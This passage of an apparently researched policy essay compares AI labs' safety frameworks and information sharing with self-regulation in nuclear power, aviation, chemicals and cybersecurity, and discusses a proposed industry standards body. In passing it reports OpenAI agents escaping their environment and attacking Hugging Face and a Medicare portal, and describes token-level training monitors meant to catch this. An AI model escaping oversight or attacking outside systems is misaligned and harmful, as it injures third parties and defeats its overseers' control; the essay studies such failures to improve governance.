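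- **All the competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety and delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could install something as good for about the same cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically sped up AI progress.

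The third promise has no such threshold, and it is close to what voluntary sharing needs for labs to adopt each other's practices. Anthropic requires strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard works and is better than its own. A competitor can supply that evidence by explaining its methods, but probably not by publishing only a reassuring blog post.

The second promise is more fragile because it depends on *all* the relevant competitors. If five have excellent safeguards and a sixth has none, the promise lapses. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to pausing in those cases.

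### Learning or erosion?

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and presents the changes as lessons from two and a half years of use. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but appreciated its honesty about this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of OpenAI's 2025 update, credits the company with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

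These descriptions can both be true of the same revision, so it helps to ask what evidence would tell learning from erosion.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Another lab could check that lesson against its own experience. Anthropic also learned that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results arrive.

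"Competitors are blazing ahead" is a different kind of reason. It may be true, and a company might be right to act on it, but it gives no information about whether a model is safe. When a lab relaxes a rule for this reason, it exposes the public to more risk than before.

The timing of a change also matters. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, excluding certain kinds of insiders from the attackers it had to defend against. It first put the standard into effect the same month. The company's explanation was reasonable. It was concerned about large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than an insider stealing the model. Still, when a company loosens a rule just as it takes effect, outsiders should want someone independent to check the explanation. The timing of the February 2026 revision looks better, since Anthropic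 made it before its models reached the higher levels.

The most direct test for erosion would be to apply the old rule and the new one to the same model. The change is erosion if the old rule would have blocked the model's release and the new one allows it, with no new safeguard or new evidence about the danger. A company could publish this comparison whenever it revises its framework. Anthropic has promised a similar comparison in its regular risk reports, which are supposed to describe any gaps between its actual safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

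By these standards, the 2026 revision looks mixed. The parts about ambiguous tests count as learning, but dropping the unconditional promise to pause counts as erosion, even if no single company could have kept that promise forever. Most of what Anthropic added in return, such as risk reports and outside reviews of them, is about telling people of the danger rather than pausing because of it.

### When a lab pays for a rule

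The strongest evidence that a company takes a rule seriously is that it makes large sacrifices to follow it. OpenAI did so in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and suspended its largest training run. It also required a new kind of monitoring for training its most capable models. Classifiers check every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This monitoring increases the computing power required by about 20%.

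On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that this required stronger safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI took its framework seriously, because a company that wanted to avoid its own rule could have found a way to classify the model as High.

However, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework at about the time its model reached the top of the scale, which is when outsiders should be most suspicious of a revision. The Financial Times had also reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders should learn more from the new text than from the dispute about the team, because anyone can compare the new requirements for a Critical model with the old ones.

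OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The general danger was already public knowledge, but OpenAI put the safeguard in place only after its own agents had attacked somebody.

Other labs now know that the method exists and roughly what it costs. Under its third promise, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match the method if its own monitoring were much weaker and the cost were similar. No comparable obligation is known to bind the other labs, and a 20% cost is much harder to accept than a patch for a jailbreak.

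### The labs outside

Some labs whose models pose risks do not take part in the exchange. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, counts xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum, but the Chinese developers and Mistral are also outside it.

xAI signed the White House accord and has published a safety framework. In July, though, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure by which crossing a threshold would affect a release. It fell from fourth place to seventh, so it now ranks below two Chinese companies, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba. Neither of those has published a safety framework. The reviewers gave them some credit for work on safety, but thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation. That is a small piece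 of evidence that a lab can do moderately well without belonging to any American exchange, and that law may be part of the reason.

Open-weight developers are a harder problem because they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download and run the model, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards by further training. If someone later finds a jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies people already have, so most of the warnings that labs exchange would come too late to help.

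Mistral responded to its failing grade by telling Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using these models can add whatever controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few firms deciding in secret what is safe. The point about scrutiny is fair, because outside researchers can study an open model much more closely than a closed one. But the point about controls doesn't help against the people who cause the most concern, since criminals won't add them. It also doesn't explain why Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and still hadn't published a framework two years later.

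Some precautions do survive the release of the weights, because the developer takes them during training. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, though it was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, which had scored 33%. Moonshot sells capable models, so it gave up something of commercial value. But the case can't count as a success for sharing. Moonshot isn't a member of the Forum, and it may have got the idea from published research or its own staff, or acted out of worry about how governments would react.

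### One weak lab among many

A single careless lab can account for most of the danger from an industry. Suppose that lab *i* has a probability p_i of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the labs' failures are independent. The chance that every lab avoids one is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

In an example with invented numbers, six labs share safety practices and have a 1% risk each, while a seventh lab outside the group has a 20% risk.

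| | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Six members at 1%, outsider at 20% | 24.7% |
| Sharing halves each member's risk | 22.4% |
| Sharing removes the members' risk entirely | 20.0% |
| Outsider's risk falls to 10%, members stay at 1% | 15.3% |

Halving the risk at all six members achieves as much as cutting the outsider's risk from 20% to 17.5%. If better protection at the members drove enough attackers to the outsider to raise its risk from 20% to 22.5%, the benefit would disappear.

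The result depends on how unevenly the risk is spread. If each of the seven labs had a 3% risk, the total risk would be 19.2%, and halving the risk at each of the six member labs would cut the total to 11.4%. Sharing within a club would then be very effective. A lab with poor safeguards but weak models might also be less dangerous than a careful lab with much stronger models.

The weakest lab can be a member of the Forum. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI, a founding member with the top score in the commitments study. A lab's membership shows that it can receive warnings, but is much weaker evidence that it acts on them.

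An outsider's release of a dangerous model can also lead members to relax their own safeguards. Suppose one member does so and its risk doubles from 1% to 2%. The total risk then rises from 24.7% to 25.4%. That member could honestly argue that its decision hardly changed the overall risk, as the third condition in OpenAI's clause requires. If all six members reason this way and double their risk, the total rises to 29.1%.

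## What sharing has achieved in nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and cybersecurity

In several older industries, a disaster at one careless company could also hurt its more careful competitors. Nuclear operators, airlines, chemical companies and computer security teams have shared safety information for decades. In some cases, researchers have counted accidents or measured pollution to find out whether the sharing helped.

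### Nuclear power: grades in a closed room

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its members' plants. *Hostages of each other*, by Rees, draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how INPO changed them. The utilities were each other's hostages because another accident at any plant might have ended the whole industry.

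An INPO inspection takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. It found that about a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years. The rest came from other utilities for that visit only, and could take good ideas home. INPO inspected every plant every two years. If the inspectors learned something useful to other plants, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant it came from.

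INPO grades each site it inspects from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives of all the nuclear utilities, 26 of them in 2010, in a private room and tells them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1 and most of the others got a 2. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

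The industry's mutual insurer also reviews the grades every year and charges well-graded sites less. It requires a utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. No utility had ever taken the second option, so membership is largely mandatory in practice.

In the best-known case, peer pressure took years to work. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met company officials, but remained dissatisfied with their response. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The episode gave INPO its reputation for clout, but INPO had relied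 on the NRC's power to close the plant.

Nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO was founded. Its chief executive, Jim Ellis, testified in 2010 that a typical reactor used to produce about 63% of its maximum output and now produced about 91%, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. He added that automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation to a sixth of its earlier level. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, likewise reports in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* that every INPO and NRC indicator improved over 20 years.

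It is much harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) describes similar gains and credits the regulator's own measures, such as keeping at least two inspectors at every site and requiring immediate notice of serious events. It doesn't mention INPO. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because a plant that rarely breaks down sells more electricity.

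INPO is the most impressive example of self-regulation, but it is also one of the hardest to test, because every nuclear utility joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is typical of concentrated industries, where almost all the firms adopt a scheme at the same time.

### Aviation: reports without punishment

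In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a national system for reporting near-misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards, alerts those who can fix them and publishes a database of the reports.

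The FAA also offers *limited immunity*. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find that a violation took place but won't impose a fine or suspension. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

The system clearly gets people to disclose information, but its effect on safety is much less certain, because a rise in reports could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), credits voluntary reporting programmes with improvements in training and maintenance, but this is the agency's judgment and not a measured effect.

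Airlines, manufacturers and the government also work together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which had a numerical target from the start. A White House commission, created in 1996 during a crisis over airline safety, called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). A second commission, required by Congress, recommended the same cut. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, both commissions wanted the FAA and the industry to work out the causes of fatal accidents together. The team studies accidents, agrees on the most useful remedies, and asks its members to adopt them.

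The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. NHTSA attributes the fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities." These causes are hard to separate. For example, the team recommended equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit high ground, and the FAA also required it. The campaign also began after several terrible crashes, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

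The remedies are voluntary for airlines, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that the team identifies, and an airline that hasn't may get more inspections. These checks cover the adoption step, which the Frontier Model Forum's public descriptions leave out, without forcing every airline to use the same remedy.

### Chemicals: who joins a voluntary scheme

The best evidence comes from the chemical industry, because many companies stayed out of its scheme, Responsible Care, and federal law made the larger plants report their toxic emissions. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in the decade to 1990. The main American trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part.

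The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to reduce their waste continually, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but, by 2000, had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

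King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used reports on 246 toxic chemicals from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than they estimated for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

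The companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. This is consistent with *adverse selection*, the tendency of a scheme to attract the participants its organizers least want. For example, people who expect to be ill are the keenest to buy health insurance. A chemical company with a bad record could likewise gain the most from membership. It could learn from cleaner companies, but it could also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it took safety seriously. If the association can't keep such companies out and outsiders can't tell members apart, careless members benefit from the reputation of careful ones.

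King and Lenox couldn't observe why companies joined. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to join, and members may have looked dirtier than non-members because they reported their emissions more honestly. But the programme didn't begin with only the industry's best performers.

After allowing for differences in size, initial pollution and several other factors, King and Lenox found that members' performance relative to similar plants improved more slowly than that of non-members. The annual difference was about a twentieth of the usual spread between companies.

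Comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left also gave a negative result, but one that was no longer statistically significant. This comparison uses only companies whose membership changed, and the number of members grew only from 130 to 160. The study therefore gives fairly weak evidence that the programme slowed its members down, and no evidence that it helped them.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, membership shielded companies from scrutiny, as critics had feared.

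### Fewer accidents but more pollution

Simply comparing companies that join a programme with those that don't can make it look worse than it is if companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, or better if those that join would have cleaned up anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying.

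In an earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate the method with Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to do some of the work Responsible Care requires anyway, so joining costs it less, and it joins. Its Louisiana plant then also belongs to a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If plants like this one then pollute less than similar plants of non-members, the programme is probably the reason.

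Instead, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method could mislead if, for example, Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. Membership would then look harmful when it wasn't. To guard against such errors, the study also predicted membership from whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. The earlier version of the study found smaller increases of 7–9% in some measures of air pollution and no average change in others. The size of the effect is uncertain, but none of the results shows that the programme reduced pollution on average.

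The same two economists got a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%.

The 69.3% figure needs some caution because, in the raw data, members' plants had *more* accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The figure comes from a model of what would have happened without the programme, in which members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The data covered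 only 304 accidents, and the estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

A second estimate, made by matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, is that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of roughly 30% compared with the members' actual accident rate. It seems more believable than the first, and it would still make the programme well worth having. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

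Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme prevented accidents but not pollution because the two improvements differ in what they cost and who benefits. A company that prevents an explosion saves on liability and insurance, and it can often do so by getting managers and workers to be more attentive. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment, and the company might gain nothing from emitting less because many of the chemicals were unregulated.

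AI labs also face some safety problems that call for knowledge and others that call for restraint. Fixing a jailbreak is like preventing an explosion, since it is often cheap and saves the company from a scandal. Delaying a profitable model is more like buying equipment to cut unregulated pollution. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that voluntary sharing can help a lab fix jailbreaks but fail to make the same lab delay a profitable model.

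The usual remedy proposed for a scheme like this is outside checks, which Responsible Care made mandatory in 2005. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Serious accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but certification evidently doesn't guarantee a large one.

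The programme may have been better at protecting companies' reputations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its programme. But if an industry body reassures the public so well that a scandal hurts only the company responsible, its rivals lose one reason to warn it, the self-interest that made sharing stable in the earlier game.

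### Cybersecurity: more receivers than senders

Computer security resembles AI safety more closely in one respect, because the danger comes from attackers who adapt. In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and the banks founded one the following year. If hackers attack one bank, it can send the others an "indicator", such as the internet address the attack came from or a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. The other banks can then block that address or file before the hackers reach them.

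Members of these centres benefit even if they contribute nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's 2003 model, described earlier, predicted that free riding would leave companies sharing nothing unless they had an extra incentive. In practice companies share more than that, partly because people in security teams know each other and expect favours in return. But the federal government's automated exchange, which opened in 2016, came close to the prediction. In 2018 an official told the news site Nextgov that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving indicators from it and only six were sending any.

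The exchange also depended heavily on a few contributors. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Officials said this was largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. By then, participation was at its lowest level since 2017.

A member that shares nothing is not always a problem. A small water company with no security staff has little to report, and protecting it takes the senders almost no extra effort. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of success, because a thousand out-of-date addresses are less useful than one timely warning. However, these figures don't show how many attacks the exchange prevented, and the Frontier Model Forum's account of its first year has the same gap.

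Few companies sent anything through the government's exchange, even though the 2015 act described in the section on competition law protected them from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they shared indicators. Removing legal risk may be necessary for sharing, but it wasn't enough in this case.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

All four industries had regulators, but that alone doesn't prove that regulators made the difference. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested this more directly by studying which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through after promising to regulate themselves.

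Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. These two findings fit together if a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while one that promises freely means it but still benefits from being watched. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the plants that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

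A voluntary scheme can also do harm if regulators use it to replace regulation rather than supplement it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gives two examples. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had their own voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating that storage. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The commission chose these examples to support its argument, so they illustrate the risk but don't show how often such schemes fail.

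In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who worked on two of the chemical studies, lists what the more successful schemes have in common: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial checks on whether members comply, and a forum for changing the rules. INPO has all three. Responsible Care had meetings and some outside pressure in the 1990s, but lacked impartial checks.

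### The industries and the labs compared

The table adds the Frontier Model Forum, as far as its public documents describe it.

| | Entry | Sanctions | Checking | Government backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** (INPO) | Every nuclear utility belongs; the insurer expects it | Bad grades in front of other chief executives; dearer insurance | Inspection every two years, partly by peers | The NRC can close a plant |
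| **Aviation** (NASA reports, joint safety team) | Pilots and others choose to report; airlines and manufacturers work with the FAA | More inspections for airlines that ignore known risks | FAA inspectors | The FAA licenses airlines and limits penalties for those who report |
| **Chemicals** (Responsible Care before 2002) | Automatic for members of the trade association | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Companies assessed themselves | Pollution and workplace safety law; compulsory emissions data |
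| **Cybersecurity** (sharing centres, federal exchange) | Voluntary | Little or nothing for staying silent | Generally none on whether members act | Legal protection for those who share |
| **AI** (Frontier Model Forum) | Firms that meet the entry conditions and pay fees | None made public for staying silent | None made public | None specific to the exchange |

On paper, the Forum most resembles the cybersecurity centres. It shares some of their strengths, such as an agreed legal basis and quick exchange between experts, and probably some of their free riding. It least resembles INPO, which people often cite as the model for an industry that wants to regulate itself.

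Unlike Responsible Care, which attracted the more polluting chemical companies, the Forum does not seem to have a problem with adverse selection so far. Its six members took the top six places in the study of the 2023 White House commitments. But those scores measured what companies had published, which is a much less direct measure of performance than tons of toxic pollution. The September 2026 White House accord looks more vulnerable to adverse selection because it had no publicly known entry conditions. One signatory, xAI, had received a failing grade for safety two months earlier.

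### How far the comparison holds

AI has only a few leading companies, which should make cooperation easier. Members of a large group can each hope that somebody else will do the work, but King and Lenox explain that a single member of a small group may care enough about the result to do more than its share. The Forum has six members, compared with INPO's 26 utilities in 2010 and about 160 chemical companies in 1996.

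But INPO included every company that ran a nuclear plant, and regulation limited competition between them. A utility that lent its best engineer to a struggling plant in another state didn't expect to lose customers as a result. AI labs sell similar products to the same people, and several developers of capable models remain outside the Forum.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill worried about similar differences when it considered an INPO for oil drilling. It recommended that the industry create a safety institute, but warned against copying INPO wholesale, because nuclear plants stayed in one place and used a few known designs, while drilling companies kept changing their technology and considered much of it secret. AI labs are much more like the drilling companies, and a Google employee on loan to inspect OpenAI would learn a great deal about its next model.

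The labs could hire inspectors who don't work for a rival, but that would take money. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees, paid salaries that matched the industry's, and had a budget of $99 million, 33 times the Forum's 2025 revenue. The AI companies could easily afford an organisation of INPO's size, so the Forum is smaller mostly because they have chosen to spend less on it.

The commission also thought a safety body should be separate from any organisation that lobbies. It ruled out the oil industry's main trade association because the association had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. INPO's chief executive said his organisation could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. The Forum also has a rule against lobbying, but it set that rule itself.

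How fast AI changes is a more serious problem. A nuclear plant inspected this year will be much the same next year, but inspectors who visited an AI lab every two years would be grading models that the lab had already replaced.

However, INPO's inspectors examine not just equipment but also training, how a plant corrects its mistakes and whether problems reach the people in charge. Those practices change more slowly than AI models do. Even without understanding the newest model in any detail, an experienced inspector might have noticed before the Hugging Face attack that early warnings were getting lost inside OpenAI.

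People also disagree much more about what counts as safe operation for an AI model than for a reactor. Engineers can count a reactor's automatic shutdowns and measure its workers' radiation exposure, and everybody agrees that both should be low. But a lab can't measure the chance that its model will help cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests showed. Without an agreed measure, chief executives could argue about their labs' grades instead of fixing the problems.

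Some parts of AI safety are easier to count. For instance, labs could agree on what it means for an agent to break out of a test environment and report how often it happens per million runs. Task difficulty would vary between labs, so the figures wouldn't be perfectly comparable, but figures from different reactors aren't either.

NASA's reporting system is probably the easiest to copy for accidents involving runaway agents. NASA can publish a pilot's report of a near-miss because it rarely helps anyone crash a plane, and many reports about runaway agents could also be public once the lab has fixed the flaw. Publishing reports wouldn't work for jailbreaks. Removing names would also protect labs less than it protects pilots, because there are so few labs.

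AI may already have had the kind of shock that pushed these industries to act. The nuclear utilities founded INPO about nine months after Three Mile Island. Less than five months have passed since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the labs still have time to act as quickly. The September accord promises outside auditors, but the public descriptions don't mention common grades or a meeting where competitors would hear them.

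The government's role is also less settled in AI. The White House acted against Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 much faster than the response came at Peach Bottom, but no independent body had spent years inspecting the model beforehand. INPO could make a credible case to a regulator because it knew the plant. The Forum has no public inspection role and no disciplinary powers like those of FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers.

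## Turning sharing into enforceable industry rules

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes rules for American stockbrokers and punishes those who break them. It is a private organisation that the brokers pay for, which makes it a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a version without government oversight, although most of FINRA's power comes from the law.

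### How FINRA binds its members

A brokerage firm that dislikes a FINRA rule on how it must supervise its staff can't just leave, because every brokerage has to belong to FINRA to trade securities. Thomas, a Harvard law student who argued for an AI version in the legal publication Lawfare, says FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Their fees fund a $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

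The firm could object to the rule while FINRA was writing it. A major rewrite goes out for public comment, needs the SEC's approval and often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

Once the rule is in force, FINRA can examine the firm and investigate suspected violations. If it finds a violation, it can fine the firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

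The Frontier Model Forum has no compulsory membership, no rules approved by a government agency, no examinations and no serious penalties. Compulsory membership matters most because the penalties depend on it. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop trading, but a lab that left the Forum or was expelled could keep selling its models.

Mandatory rules can still be weakly enforced, though. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, complained that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than spend what it takes to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but in the first year it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may have an interest in finding FINRA too lenient, but it is still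 surprising that FINRA labelled none.

The same problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose that releasing a model a month early, without the required tests, is worth $300 million to a lab, and that an SRO catches half of all violations. A fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter the lab. Suspending the model might work better because the cost to the lab rises with the model's success. If the model earns $300 million a month, a suspension of just over two months would be enough. But a suspension also hurts customers who rely on the model, so an SRO might hesitate to use it.

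### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, that the United States establish a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Labs would help design the tests at first. Eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that labs couldn't train their models to pass.

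At first, labs would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before release in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

Starting with a voluntary stage is sensible, since nobody yet knows how well the tests would work. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic argument for starting this way but said, according to Kahn, that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

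In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog to have a board with an independent majority and to be running "before year-end." According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the agency's first day to block a model's release.

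Hassabis's plan quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it "thoughtful", and David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating the industry, saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

The federal part then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

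### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI has confirmed only the outline of this work. In a policy document, it has also promised to build a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support."

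On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The name, the timetable and most of the details come from unnamed sources.

The proposed standards body's planned work includes supporting outside tests before a model's release, setting rules for reporting incidents, turning the labs' earlier promises into specific practices, and setting qualifications for auditors, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Setting auditor qualifications could make the White House accord more useful, because a public list of qualified auditors would make it easier to see whether the companies had kept their promise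 of outside audits.

The founders reportedly hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but members of the planning group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The founders also hadn't settled who could join the Authority or who would lead it, though the companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive. Stan notes that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers, which is the most important gap if its rules are meant to be binding.

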